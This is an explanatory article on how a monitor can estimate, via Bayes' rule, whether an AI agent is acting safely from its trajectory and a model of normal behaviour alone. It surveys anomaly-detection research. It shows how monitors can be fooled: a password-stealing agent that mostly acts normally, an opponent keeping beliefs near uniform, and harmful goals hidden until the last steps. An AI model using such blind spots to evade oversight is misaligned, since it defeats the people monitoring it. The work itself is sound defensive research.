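# Estimating whether an agent is acting safely from its trajectory and a model of normal behaviour alone

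## What the monitor observes and what Bayes' rule requires

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that chooses one action after another in some environment, usually to complete a task. Examples include a self-driving car and a language model that edits code and runs commands on a computer. People who deploy agents often add a monitor, which is a program or person that watches the agent and can raise an alarm or halt it. The theory of monitoring comes mainly from hypothesis testing in statistics, anomaly detection in engineering, and AI research on how one agent can model another.

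A monitor may have records of thousands of ordinary runs, which show how the agent acts when all is well, but no record of the agent acting unsafely. From these and the record of a new run, it has to estimate the probability that the agent is acting safely. The obvious tool is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, which compares how probable the new run would be if the agent were acting safely with how probable it would be if the agent were acting unsafely. The monitor has no description of unsafe behaviour from which to calculate the second probability.

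### Policies and trajectories

Suppose a software agent works on a code repository and at each step takes one of four actions: reading a file, writing a file, running the tests or making a network call. The state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, such as the contents of the files, the output of the last test run and the user's instructions. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent's trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂, …, s_T, a_T.

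The monitor's estimate of the policy of a safely acting agent is the normal model. For the repository agent, let the normal model be a read with probability 0.60, a write with 0.25, a test run with 0.14 and a network call with 0.01, the same at every step. (A real agent's probabilities would depend heavily on the state. An agent that has just written a file is much likelier to run the tests.)

*Autonomous Agents Modelling Other Agents* (Albrecht and Stone, 2018), a survey of how one agent can predict another, defines the policy more generally, as the probability of an action given the whole history of observations. This is useful for safety because a single policy can then describe an agent that behaves well for an hour and then changes course, with the elapsed hour counted as part of the history. The formulas below keep the shorter notation and let the state include whatever part of the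 history matters. The survey also points out that a model with deterministic choices cannot account for mistakes or deliberate randomness, which is a good reason to work with probabilities from the start.

A monitor that checks each action separately can miss a problem in the trajectory as a whole. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when a model worked alone for very long periods, every step could look acceptable while the sequence led to an outcome nobody would have approved. OpenAI responded by adding a monitor that reviews the trajectory as it grows.

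### Three questions about safety

"Is it safe?" can mean several things, and published monitors differ over which of them they answer.

Asking whether an agent is acting safely can mean asking whether a particular run was harmful. *TRACE* (2026), a method for long agent runs, treats this as a classification problem. It learns from trajectories with binary labels, then predicts the label of a new trajectory. The method compresses a long run into a small summary that keeps what matters for the label. This is a good approach for anyone who has labelled harmful runs.

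The question can also be whether harm will follow. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) defines risk as the probability that a system will violate a stated specification within the next h steps, and a monitor as a function that maps the observations so far to a number between 0 and 1. *ProbGuard* (2025) applies the same idea to language-model agents. It reduces the current situation to an abstract state, a short list of true-or-false facts, and looks up that state in a learned Markov chain (a model in which the next state depends only on the present one). It then computes the probability that the run will stay safe from there, and intervenes if the probability falls below a threshold. *ProbGuard* calls this probability P_safe, which can be confusing because it is a forecast of the rest of the run.

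It can also mean "is this agent following a safe policy?" This question is about the source of the actions, and its answer can differ from the answers to the other two. An agent with a safe policy might run the tests and wipe a customer database because somebody had pointed the test configuration at the live server. An agent with an unsafe policy of copying any password it finds could complete fifty harmless runs because it never finds one. From here on, "probability of safety" means the probability that the policy behind the trajectory is the safe one.

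### Why there may be no unsafe examples

The usual way to tell two classes apart is to collect examples of both. This often fails for unsafe agents, partly because the worst behaviour is so rare that even a very large archive can yield no real examples of it. In March 2026, the technology news site IT Brief UK reported on OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents. The system had covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months, and no real conversation had triggered its highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour. These figures come from OpenAI and count only what the monitor caught, so they do not measure how often agents misbehave.

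Unsafe behaviour is also dangerous to produce. Nobody wants to let an agent leak real credentials in order to record what that looks like. The cost of caution shows up even in toy problems. In a two-dimensional navigation task in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019), the map contained a trap region. Learners that trained only on real trajectories tended to stay out of the trap during training, so they learned nothing about it, and then frequently fell into it once deployed. (The paper's own method got round this with synthetic trajectories.)

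Another obstacle is behaviour of a kind nobody has seen before. OpenAI found failures in limited internal use that its existing tests had not captured, and concluded that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour. This seems the hardest obstacle to overcome, because money and careful staging can produce more examples of known failures, but even a large collection of past failures is only a sample of what earlier agents did wrong.

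Researchers who build detectors for language-model agents face the same shortage. *TrajAD* (2026) reports a lack of datasets that contrast normal trajectories with anomalous ones, since existing collections supply good examples for agents to imitate. It therefore created anomalous trajectories by perturbing normal ones.

In machine learning, learning from examples of only one class is called one-class classification. Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, describe it as the case in which the negative class is "either absent, poorly sampled or not well defined". Engineers have long had this problem with machines such as helicopter gearboxes, for which they have many records of healthy running but few of catastrophic failure. A one-class classifier draws a boundary around the class it has examples of and reports whether a new case falls inside. This result is less informative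 than a probability of safety, and some monitors are deliberately designed to give no posterior.

### The likelihood of a trajectory

To get a probability, the monitor first needs the likelihood, which is the probability that a given policy would have produced the observed trajectory. The trajectory arises step by step, so its probability is a product:

P(trajectory | π) = P(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × … × P(s_T | s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) × π(a_T | s_T)

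The factors written with π come from the agent and give the probability that it chooses each action in the state it is in. The factors written with P come from the environment and give the probability of the starting state and the probability of each later state given the state and action before it. The environment factors are hard to compute. For the repository agent, the monitor would need the probability that the tests pass after a particular edit, or that a remote server returns a particular page.

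Fortunately it can usually do without them. Let π_N be the normal model and π_U the unsafe model, that is, the policy the monitor assumes for an agent that is not acting safely. The Bayes factor is the likelihood under the first divided by the likelihood under the second. If both hypotheses place the agent in the same environment, each environment factor appears once above the line and once below, and cancels:

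Bayes factor = [π_N(a₁ | s₁) / π_U(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_N(a₂ | s₂) / π_U(a₂ | s₂)] × … × [π_N(a_T | s_T) / π_U(a_T | s_T)]

For each action, Bayes' rule requires one ratio, the Bayes factor, which is the action's probability under the safe model divided by its probability under the unsafe model. The factor favours safety when it is above 1 and the unsafe model when it is below 1. The monitor does not need to model how test suites or servers behave.

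Robotics uses the same simplification. In the running example of *Permissive Safety Through Trusted Inference* (2026), a vehicle interacts with a pedestrian, and the robot keeps a belief about which type of agent it is facing. After each step, it multiplies its belief in each type by the probability that this type would have taken the observed action in that state, then rescales. The update has no term for how the world changes. The paper also describes an opponent that learned to exploit this update by acting so that the robot's belief stayed close to uniform. In the notation above, such an opponent keeps every ratio near 1, so the product also stays near 1 unless the run is long enough for small differences to accumulate.

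The environment factors cancel only if they are the same under both hypotheses, and this condition is easily violated. If agents typically become unsafe because somebody has planted hostile instructions in a web page, states containing such pages are more common under the unsafe hypothesis than under the normal one, and cancelling the environment factors discards evidence. The factors also generally do not cancel when the monitor observes less than the agent does, because the monitor must then sum the likelihood over all the hidden states consistent with its observations, and the environment factors are inside that sum. A version of this problem affects the forecasts of harm in *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring*, where even the ideal monitor can misjudge the risk because its observations do not fully match the system.

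The environment factors matter in a different Bayesian approach to safety. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) studies a system that keeps a posterior over theories of the world and uses it to estimate whether a proposed action would do harm. In the simplest case, a theory is a model of how states follow from actions, and the data are observed state transitions. From the same log, this system would learn from how the world responded to the agent's actions, while the policy monitor would learn from which actions the agent picked.

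### Bayes' rule and the missing term

With two hypotheses, safe and unsafe, Bayes' rule gives the posterior, the probability of safety after the monitor has seen the trajectory:

P(safe | trajectory) = P(trajectory | safe) P(safe) / [P(trajectory | safe) P(safe) + P(trajectory | unsafe) P(unsafe)]

The same rule is easier to handle in odds, where the odds of safety are the probability of safe divided by the probability of unsafe:

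posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

The probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds. If the prior odds are even and the Bayes factor is 10, the posterior odds are 10 and the probability of safety is 10/11, or about 0.91.

The normal model supplies P(trajectory | safe), up to the environment factors that cancel. Somebody has to choose the prior, P(safe), which is the probability that the agent is safe before anyone looks at the run. The monitor still lacks **P(trajectory | unsafe)**, the probability that an unsafe agent would have produced exactly this trajectory. More normal data improves the estimate of the Bayes factor's numerator but does not help estimate the denominator.

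The monitor also cannot leave out the unsafe hypothesis. If the safe policy is the only candidate, its posterior probability is 1 for any trajectory to which the normal model gives nonzero probability, because the candidates' posterior probabilities must sum to 1.

In what Albrecht and Stone call type-based reasoning, the observer starts with a set of candidate behaviours, or types, each a complete specification of how an agent acts. It assigns them prior probabilities and updates these by Bayes' rule as it observes actions. If the set contains the true type, or one similar enough, the observer can often identify it after only a few observations. Albrecht and Stone cite experiments in a pursuit game on a grid where the method performed well with types that were only similar to the true one. According to their survey, an expert can write down the types, the observer can learn them from earlier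 interactions, or a program can hypothesise them from the task. The safety monitor got its normal model from earlier interactions, but these contain no unsafe agent. It therefore has to construct the unsafe type some other way, even if only as a deliberately vague model that spreads its probability widely.

### Ten steps of the repository agent

Suppose the repository agent takes ten steps: six reads, two writes, one test run and one network call. With the environment factors left out, the likelihood of that sequence under the normal model is

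0.60⁶ × 0.25² × 0.14 × 0.01 ≈ 4.08 × 10⁻⁶

or about one in 245,000. It is tempting to take this as a sign that something is wrong. On its own it is no sign of anything.

There are 4¹⁰ possible sequences of ten actions, a little over a million, and their probabilities sum to 1. The most probable one, ten reads in a row, has a likelihood of only 0.006. Longer runs have far lower likelihoods. A hundred-step run whose action frequencies match the normal model exactly, with 60 reads, 25 writes, 14 test runs and one network call, has a likelihood of about 5 × 10⁻⁴³. An alarm that went off whenever the likelihood fell below a fixed value would therefore mostly detect long runs.

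The probability is small partly because it is for one exact order of the actions, and the order carries no information here. The 2,520 possible orders of six reads, two writes, one test run and one network call have a combined probability of about 1%. Even the most probable set of counts (seven reads, two writes and a test run) occurs in fewer than 9% of normal runs.

There is a further oddity. The most probable outcome of a random process need not be a typical one, as *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs, explains with a bell curve in many dimensions. The density is highest at the centre, yet almost all the probability lies in a thin shell some distance out. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) offers this as a possible reason for an embarrassing result, that several kinds of generative model could not tell their own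 training data from foreign data by likelihood. For sequences like the agent's, *CULT* (2022) gives the standard definition. A sequence of n independent draws is typical, within a tolerance ε, if

H − ε ≤ −(1/n) log P(x₁, …, x_n) ≤ H + ε

where H is the entropy, the average value of −log p for a single draw. With natural logarithms, the normal model of the repository agent has an entropy of about 0.97 per step. The observed run comes out at 1.24 and ten straight reads at 0.51. With a tolerance of 0.3, the run with the alarming likelihood is typical, and the most probable run of all is not.

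Typicality is a better measure than raw likelihood, but it is not foolproof. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs* reports that its success varied drastically with the generative model, even on the same pairs of data sets. Typicality also compares the run only with the normal model, so it cannot supply the missing term in Bayes' rule.

Even with the same run and the same normal model, the probability of safety depends heavily on how likely an unsafe agent would be to produce that run. A prior probability of safety of 0.9 gives prior odds of 9. If an unsafe agent would have produced this exact run with probability 4.08 × 10⁻⁵, the Bayes factor is 0.1, the posterior odds are 0.9 and the probability of safety drops to 0.47. If it would have done so with probability 4.08 × 10⁻⁷, the Bayes factor is 10 and the probability of safety rises to 0.99.

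The same holds for the one action in the run that looks suspicious, a network call, which has probability 0.01 under the model of normal behaviour. If an unsafe agent makes such a call in one step out of ten, the call multiplies the odds of safety by 0.1. But an unsafe agent might avoid the network, say because the company logs outgoing traffic, and make a call in only one step out of a thousand. The call would then multiply the odds of safety by 10.

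## Using a deliberately vague model of unsafe behaviour

The vaguest unsafe model gives every action the same probability in every state. For the repository agent, that means 0.25 each for a read, a write, a test run and a network call. Bayes' rule requires some unsafe model, and the argument for the uniform one is that it assumes the least. An uneven model would assume that unsafe agents prefer some actions to others, which shouldn't be assumed without evidence. Using the uniform model doesn't require believing that unsafe agents really choose their actions uniformly at random.

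A vague model also limits how much a wrong assumption can distort the estimate. Suppose a designer assumes that unsafe agents never use the network. A single network call would then raise the estimated probability of safety to 1, whatever else the agent did. Under the uniform model, every action has probability 0.25, so no single action can multiply the odds of safety by more than 4.

### Flat densities and reference measures

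Engineers were building monitors on this principle by the early 1990s. Smyth (1993), in *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, describes one for the large antennas that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses to track spacecraft. A neural network sorted each four-second window of sensor data into normal running or one of three common faults. Thousands of other faults were possible, each too rare to model separately, so Smyth added an extra "unknown" state to cover them all. Within fixed limits on the sensor features, this state had a flat density, so no reading was more likely than any other. (Density is the counterpart of probability for quantities that vary continuously.)

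During a test on an antenna at Goldstone, California, the monitor reported the unknown state between the eighth and tenth minutes, before the experimenters had introduced any fault. The raw data turned out to contain large transients of unknown origin, although the report had at first looked like a false alarm. Smyth also left known faults out of the network's training and then tested the monitor on them. Even with such a crude assumption, it classified them as unknown every time.

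Smyth called the choice of a density for data of unknown origin "basically ill-posed", but defended making one on practical grounds. The alternative was to pick an alarm threshold on the normal density by hand, which is hard to justify too. With a flat density for such data and a prior, Bayes' rule sets the threshold.

Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994) dealt with neural networks that monitor oil flow in pipelines, whose output can be unreliable when an input is unlike the training data. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) restates Bishop's result that, if novel inputs are uniform over a region, the Bayesian decision is to reject any input whose density under the normal data falls below a threshold. It adds that, under the same assumption, no other score catches more novel inputs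 at any given false-alarm rate.

The general version comes from Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*. They compare the unknown distribution of normal data with a known distribution, the reference measure, which stands in for the anomalies. Let h(x) be the density of normal data at x relative to the reference measure. In the terms used here, h(x) is a Bayes factor. If a case comes from the normal distribution with probability s and from the reference measure with probability 1 − s, then

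P(normal | x) = s h(x) / [s h(x) + 1 − s]

This probability is above one half exactly when h(x) is above (1 − s)/s, the prior odds of an anomaly. A monitor with a prior probability of safety of 0.9 would therefore rate an agent as more likely unsafe than safe only if the Bayes factor were below 1/9.

The formula also explains a common shortcut in anomaly detection, which is to generate artificial cases, label them anomalous and train an ordinary classifier to separate them from the normal data. Steinwart and colleagues show that this is sound if the artificial cases come from the reference measure in the right proportion. They also point out that many popular methods based on density estimation implicitly assume a uniform reference measure. Anyone who raises an alarm whenever the normal density is low has therefore in effect made Smyth's assumption, even if they claim to have assumed nothing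 about anomalies. This seems to count in favour of the explicit uniform model.

### The uniform model applied to a trajectory

With K possible actions, the uniform model gives every sequence of T actions the same probability, 1/K^T. The odds of safety are then

posterior odds = prior odds × K^T × [π_N(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_N(a_T | s_T)]

The trajectory enters this formula only through its length and its likelihood under the normal model. If the prior odds are even, taking logarithms and dividing by T shows that the probability of safety is above one half exactly when

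−(1/T) log [π_N(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_N(a_T | s_T)] < log K

The left-hand side is the average surprise per step, which also appears in the definition of typicality. With four actions, the limit on the right is log 4, or about 1.39. The observed ten-step run averages 1.24, which is below the limit, so it counts as evidence of safety.

The factor K^T corrects for length, which a fixed threshold on the likelihood does not. *Model-Based Multiple Instance Learning* (2017) found the same problem in detecting unusual sets of points, where unadjusted likelihoods ranked large sets as less normal than they were. The repository agent's hundred-step run had a likelihood of about 5 × 10⁻⁴³, but a uniform agent would produce it with probability 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, so the Bayes factor is about 8 × 10¹⁷ in favour of safety.

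For the ten-step run, the likelihood is 0.25¹⁰, or about 9.54 × 10⁻⁷, under the uniform model, compared with 4.08 × 10⁻⁶ under the normal model. The Bayes factor in favour of safety is therefore about 4.28, which raises the probability that the agent is safe from a prior of 0.5 to 0.81, even though the run contains a rare network call.

| Action | Normal model | Uniform model | Factor per action | Times in the run | Combined factor |
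|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read | 0.60 | 0.25 | 2.4 | 6 | 191 |
| Write | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Test run | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 |
| Network call | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The network call divides the odds of safety by 25, which alone would cut the probability from 0.5 to 0.04. Each read multiplies the odds by 2.4, so the six reads together multiply them by 191, because a random agent would seldom read so much. Four reads are enough to outweigh one network call.

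Some of the other entries are odd. Running the tests counts against the agent because a random agent would run them more often than a normal one does. Ten reads in a row get the best score possible for a ten-step run, with a Bayes factor of about 6,300 and a probability of safety of 0.9998. This same run failed the typicality test, and an agent stuck in a loop opening the same file would produce it.

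### Why normal data cannot settle the matter

Astronomers have the same gap in their data when a sky survey might find a kind of object that nobody has seen. In *Bayesian Anomaly Detection and Classification*, Roberts, Bassett and Lochner (2019) give each known class a probability and add another class for anomalies. Astronomers can estimate an anomaly's likelihood from data if they have seen examples of it. Otherwise, the likelihood "reduces essentially to a prior" about what anomalies are like. Roberts and colleagues suggest simple choices such as a broad bell curve or a flat function, and warn that the method may miss the anomaly entirely if the prior is completely wrong.

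The model of unsafe behaviour is a second prior, separate from the prior probability that the agent is safe. A monitor could correctly assume that one agent in ten is unsafe and still compute a badly wrong posterior because its model of how unsafe agents behave is wrong.

Roberts and colleagues also suggest ranking cases from least to most probable under the known classes, which avoids the need for an anomaly likelihood. Someone who knows roughly what fraction of cases are anomalous can then decide where to cut the list. With one normal class and trajectories of equal length, however, this ranks runs by suspicion in exactly the same order as the uniform model, without giving a probability that each run is safe.

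Pimentel, Monteiro and colleagues (2018) argue in *Deep Active Learning for Anomaly Detection* that finding the anomalies in an unlabelled mix of normal and anomalous data is undecidable without an assumption about anomalies. They picture a plot with several clusters of points, one of them especially dense, and a scatter of isolated points. From the plot alone, the anomalies could be the dense cluster (a thousand copies of the same fraud, say), the isolated points, or some of each. A detector will still mark some points as anomalous, but which ones it marks depends on its capacity, meaning how intricate a pattern it can learn. A simple model would tend to mark the dense cluster, and a flexible one would mark the isolated points.

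In their experiments on handwritten digits, which detector worked better depended on the kind of anomaly. In one experiment, the anomalies were about 600 zeros, made scarce and given false labels. An expert could check 800 cases. A detector built on a classifier found fewer than 500 of the anomalies, and one built on an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct its inputs, found only 30. When the anomalies were instead digits that a weak classifier had misclassified, the autoencoder did well and the classifier-based detector did not.

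Clean records of safe runs help a monitor by showing which behaviour is normal, but they do not limit what the unsafe policy could be. Järve and colleagues cite a similar result, a theorem by Fang and colleagues that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input from familiar data alone.

The uniform model is therefore an assumption about unsafe agents like any other. This doesn't refute it, but its supporters have to show that it is reasonable. Their main claim is that it is neutral.

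### How the division of actions changes the answer

Suppose the company upgrades its logging software, which now splits reads into ten actions according to the type of file. The normal agent uses all ten equally often, so each has a probability of 0.06. The agent's behaviour hasn't changed, and the type of file carries no information about safety. But there are now 13 possible actions instead of four, so the uniform model gives each a probability of 1/13. The Bayes factor for the same ten steps falls from 4.28 to 0.56, and the probability of safety falls from 0.81 to 0.36.

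Reading now counts as evidence of danger because a uniform agent spends ten out of every thirteen steps reading, or 77%, compared with the normal agent's 60%. If the upgrade had split network calls into ten kinds instead, the imagined unsafe agent would spend 77% of its steps making network calls, and a run with only one network call would look very safe. The table gives the results for the same run from a prior of 0.5, and assumes that the normal agent divides its actions evenly among the new kinds.

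| How the log divides the actions | Reads by a uniform agent | Network calls by a uniform agent | Bayes factor | Probability of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four actions | 25% | 25% | 4.28 | 0.81 |
| Ten kinds of read | 77% | 8% | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Ten kinds of network call | 8% | 77% | 56,000 | 0.99998 |
| 60 kinds of read, 25 of write, 14 of test run, one network call | 60% | 1% | 1 | 0.50 |

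In the last row, the normal model assigns each of the hundred actions a probability of 0.01, so it is identical to the uniform unsafe model. The monitor's estimate therefore stays at its prior, however long the run is.

*Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) proves the equivalent for continuous data. It considers changes of representation that lose no information, such as describing a point by its distance and direction instead of its coordinates. Such a change stretches some regions and squeezes others, and the density falls wherever the points spread apart. Under weak assumptions, there is always a change that makes the normal data uniform, so that every input has the same density and also passes the typicality test. Other changes can rank the points by density in any order. The problem remains even when the density model is perfect, so collecting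 more normal runs would not help.

The monitor's designer can stop the answer from depending on how finely the log divides actions. The designer fixes the four broad categories in advance, gives each a probability of 0.25, and has both models divide each category into finer kinds in the same proportions. The finer detail then cancels, and the answer stays at 0.81 however detailed the log becomes. In the terms of Steinwart and colleagues, the designer has fixed the reference measure. Anyone who uses a uniform model should do this, but it assumes that an unsafe agent makes a network call in a quarter of its steps. That is a definite claim about unsafe agents, so the model no longer looks neutral.

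Järve and colleagues conjecture that a suitable change of representation can always make the anomalies uniform, and leave the question to future work. Even if they are right, finding that representation would seem to require knowing how anomalies behave, and the uniform model was needed because that information was missing.

### Random agents and harmful agents

How the monitor divides behaviour into actions matters most for agents that act by writing text. Suppose the monitor treats each character of a command as a separate action and spreads probability evenly over the 95 printable characters. The uniform model then gives any twenty-character command a probability of about 3 × 10⁻⁴⁰. If the agent writes a twenty-character command that sends a password file to an outside server, and the normal model gives this command a probability of one in a billion, the Bayes factor is more than 10³⁰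 in favour of safety. This happens because the uniform model represents an unsafe agent that types random characters, and any working command looks normal by comparison.

Coarser categories make the numbers less absurd, but the uniform model can still make an unsafe agent look safe. An agent that steals data has to find it first, so it reads a lot, as a normal agent does. Suppose the repository agent reads eight files and makes two network calls. Fewer than one normal run in 200 has two or more network calls in ten steps. Yet the Bayes factor for the normal model over the uniform one is 2.4⁸ × 0.04², or about 1.76, so the probability of safety rises from 0.5 to 0.64. If the agent kept up the same mix of actions, the probability would climb towards 1.

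Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, state that a threshold on the normal density is the best rule if novelties are uniformly distributed, which they consider extremely unlikely. The rule can perform arbitrarily badly when novelties are far from uniform and overlap substantially with normal cases. An unsafe agent that does most of its work in the ordinary way fits that description. Smyth's antennas were an easier case because a faulty sensor has no goal that would make it behave like a healthy one. A uniform model may also be adequate for catching an agent that has broken down and is acting erratically.

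Scott and Blanchard propose to replace the uniform assumption with more data. Besides the clean records, their method needs an unlabelled sample that may contain some novelties, such as an archive of recent runs that nobody has reviewed. Let π be the share of unsafe runs in the archive. Then, for any run,

density in the archive / density in the clean records = (1 − π) + π × (density if unsafe / density if safe)

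The left-hand side can be estimated by training a classifier to tell the archive from the clean records. It increases with the ratio on the right, so ranking runs by it gives the best possible order for any unsafe policy, without having to specify the policy. This requires the safe runs in the archive to resemble the clean records. If users have started giving the agent new kinds of task, the classifier will pick up that change too.

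The method also needs π to be above zero. The bound Scott and Blanchard prove on its errors grows in proportion to 1/π, so the archive must be very large if unsafe runs are rare. If the archive contains no unsafe runs, the classifier is trained to separate two identical distributions and may learn an arbitrarily poor rule. To prevent this, they mix a small proportion of artificial uniform cases into the archive. If the archive contains real novelties, they outweigh the artificial cases. Otherwise, the method falls back on the uniform model. A monitor without such an archive needs a model of unsafe behaviour that takes the agent's goal into account if that goal may be harmful.

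## Building a model of unsafe behaviour without examples of it

The people who run the repository agent know which files hold passwords and which commands send data out of the company, so they can describe how an agent would act if it were stealing passwords, even if no agent has ever done so. Their description would be a guess, like the uniform model, but unlike that model it would draw on what people know about harmful goals. Similarly, the manager of a bank that has never been robbed knows that robbers want money and can guess how they would behave in the lobby.

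Suppose the designer imagines an agent that does the user's task as cover while it looks for passwords to copy to an outside server. Most of its work would look ordinary, but one step in ten would be a network call. The designer settles on a read with probability 0.55, a write with 0.23, a test run with 0.12 and a network call with 0.10. The likelihood of the ten-step run under this model is

0.55⁶ × 0.23² × 0.12 × 0.10 ≈ 1.76 × 10⁻⁵

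The normal model gives the run a likelihood of 4.08 × 10⁻⁶, so the Bayes factor is about 0.232. This lowers the probability of safety from a prior of 0.5 to 0.19, whereas the uniform model's Bayes factor of 4.28 raised it to 0.81. The difference comes mostly from the ordinary actions. A thief reads nearly as much as a normal agent does, so each read now multiplies the odds of safety by only 1.09 instead of 2.4. Six reads therefore no longer outweigh the network call, which divides the odds by 10.

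### Policies derived from harmful goals

Choosing four numbers by hand is easy, but a realistic policy needs different numbers in every state. Inverse planning derives them from a goal. The observer assumes that the agent acts rationally given its goals and beliefs, then works backwards from the actions to the goals and beliefs that could have led to them. *AutoToM* (2025), a method for inferring what an agent believes and wants, describes this approach and credits it to a 2009 paper by Baker and colleagues.

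To build an unsafe model this way, the designer first lists some harmful goals, such as stealing passwords, planting a flaw in the code or disabling the logs. For each goal g, a planning program works out the value Q_g(s, a) of taking action a in state s, meaning how much the action helps to achieve the goal. The policy for that goal is then

π_g(a | s) = exp(β × Q_g(s, a)) / [sum over all actions b of exp(β × Q_g(s, b))]

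so an action's probability rises with its value. The number β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 every action is equally likely, which is the uniform model again, and at very high β the agent almost always takes the best action available.

Finally, the designer gives each goal a weight, P(g | unsafe), and averages the likelihoods. With the environment factors left out,

P(trajectory | unsafe) = sum over goals g of P(g | unsafe) × π_g(a₁ | s₁) × … × π_g(a_T | s_T)

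The designer doesn't have to know which harmful goal an agent might have, because the goals that best predict its actions come to dominate the sum as the run gets longer.

The estimate depends heavily on β. If each action had the same value in every state, the thief's four probabilities would follow from β = 1 and values of 1.70 for a read, 0.83 for a write, 0.18 for a test run and 0 for a network call. With the same values and β = 2, the thief would read in 80% of its steps and make a network call in fewer than 3%. The probability of safety after the ten-step run would then be 0.45 instead of 0.19. The designer can't learn from records of safe runs how competent an unsafe agent would be, so β is another guess.

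The method's main advantage is that the values would change from state to state. A network call is much more useful to a thief that has read a password file than to one that has found nothing, so a call right after such a read would count heavily against the agent. The same call after reading a list of software packages might hardly count.

*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) tested inverse planning on a simulated computer intrusion with 20 possible goals, each a set of attacks on up to ten servers. The method assumes that the agent repeatedly plans a few steps ahead with limited effort. It ranked the true goal first in 65% of cases a quarter of the way through a run, and in 87% by halfway. The more standard method computes a policy for every goal in advance, using the formula above. It did no better than chance after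 five hours of computation, because there were too many states to cover. When the researchers gave the standard method the states of the test runs beforehand, it ranked the true goal first in 94% of cases at the quarter mark.

The results are encouraging for a list of 20 goals, but every agent in the test was an attacker. The experiment shows that an observer can tell one attack from another, which may be easier than telling an attacker from an employee doing maintenance. Some of the runs also came from the planning model the method assumed, although the method still performed fairly well in two other simulated tasks when the planners differed.

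An observer that has recordings to learn from doesn't need to assume that the agent plans near-rationally. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) learns one policy for each candidate goal from demonstrations, which captures agents that are clumsy or biased in systematic ways. A monitor with no unsafe examples could learn such policies only for legitimate goals.

Some goals also cannot be told apart by observing behaviour. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) try to infer the objectives of language models from their outputs, and stress that many objectives can explain the same behaviour equally well. They therefore estimate a distribution over objectives instead of a single best guess, and check whether it narrows as evidence comes in. A monitor faces this problem when a harmful goal requires the same actions as the user's task until the last few steps. Until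 then, the Bayes factor against that goal stays near 1 and the probability of safety stays near the prior.

### Altering normal runs

A designer who can't specify what an unsafe agent would want may still be able to say how its runs would differ from normal ones. The designer can then train a classifier on artificial anomalies, as before, but make them by altering normal runs instead of drawing them from a uniform distribution. If the training set contains equal numbers of normal and altered runs, and the classifier's probabilities are accurate, its odds that a run is normal estimate the Bayes factor. The altered runs take the place of the unsafe model, so nobody has to write down a probability for each action, which would be hard when the actions are pieces of text.

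*TrajAD* created anomalies by using a program to alter one step in a good run, usually near the middle, for example by replacing a valid tool call with an incorrect one. A language model then continued the run from there, consistently with the error. This produced 31,742 anomalous runs, each paired with its original. A small language model trained on these pairs detected 82% of the anomalies in runs outside its training data, compared with 69% for the same model without the training. It also did well on tasks in simulated physical environments when trained only on other kinds of task.

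The anomalies in *TrajAD* were failed tasks, wasted steps and agents that carried on when they should have stopped. These are signs of incompetence, and an agent skilled at stealing passwords might show none of them. The test anomalies also came from the same process as the training anomalies, so the results don't show how the detector would perform on failures that arose in some other way.

In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) trained a detector only on good runs, partly by teaching it to match each run with its task. To set the alarm threshold and for part of the testing, Advani used good runs into which a language model had inserted one to three invalid steps. Advani acknowledges that evaluating on synthetic anomalies risks circularity, and offers tests on failures from outside sources as a partial remedy. In those tests, the detector caught 86% of 3,802 anomalous runs from a security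 benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from multi-agent systems. But the outside sets contained no normal runs, so they can't be used to measure how many false alarms the detector would raise on similar material.

An alteration can also be too small or too crude. If it is too small, the altered run is still normal, and the classifier learns to treat normal runs as unsafe. If it is too crude, the classifier learns to recognise behaviour that no agent would ever produce. Perini, Rudolph and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-aware Evaluation of Auxiliary Anomalies with the Expected Anomaly Posterior*, propose a score for the quality of a synthetic anomaly x:

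score(x) = [a + n × P(x) × P(anomaly | x)] / [a + b + n × P(x)]

In this formula, n is the number of training examples and P(x) is an estimate of how common cases like x are, so n × P(x) is roughly the number of similar examples in the training data. P(anomaly | x) comes from an existing detector. The constants a and b set the starting guess for the fraction of cases that are anomalies, a / (a + b). The score is therefore the detector's estimate, moved towards the starting guess when the training data contains few similar examples.

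Suppose the starting guess is 5%, with a = 0.05 and b = 0.95. A synthetic case with two similar training examples scores 0.62 if it has a 90% chance of being anomalous and 0.02 if it is certainly normal. A case unlike anything in the data scores 0.05. The highest-scoring synthetic anomalies are therefore clearly abnormal but still resemble real data. Despite its name, the Expected Anomaly Posterior is for choosing training examples and doesn't give the probability that an agent is safe.

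Perini and colleagues tested the score on 40 collections of images and tabular data. They mixed real anomalies with mislabelled normal examples and with examples from unrelated collections. The score ranked a real anomaly above a mislabelled or unrelated example about 80% of the time for images and 82% for tabular data, compared with 74% and 72% for the best of twelve other methods.

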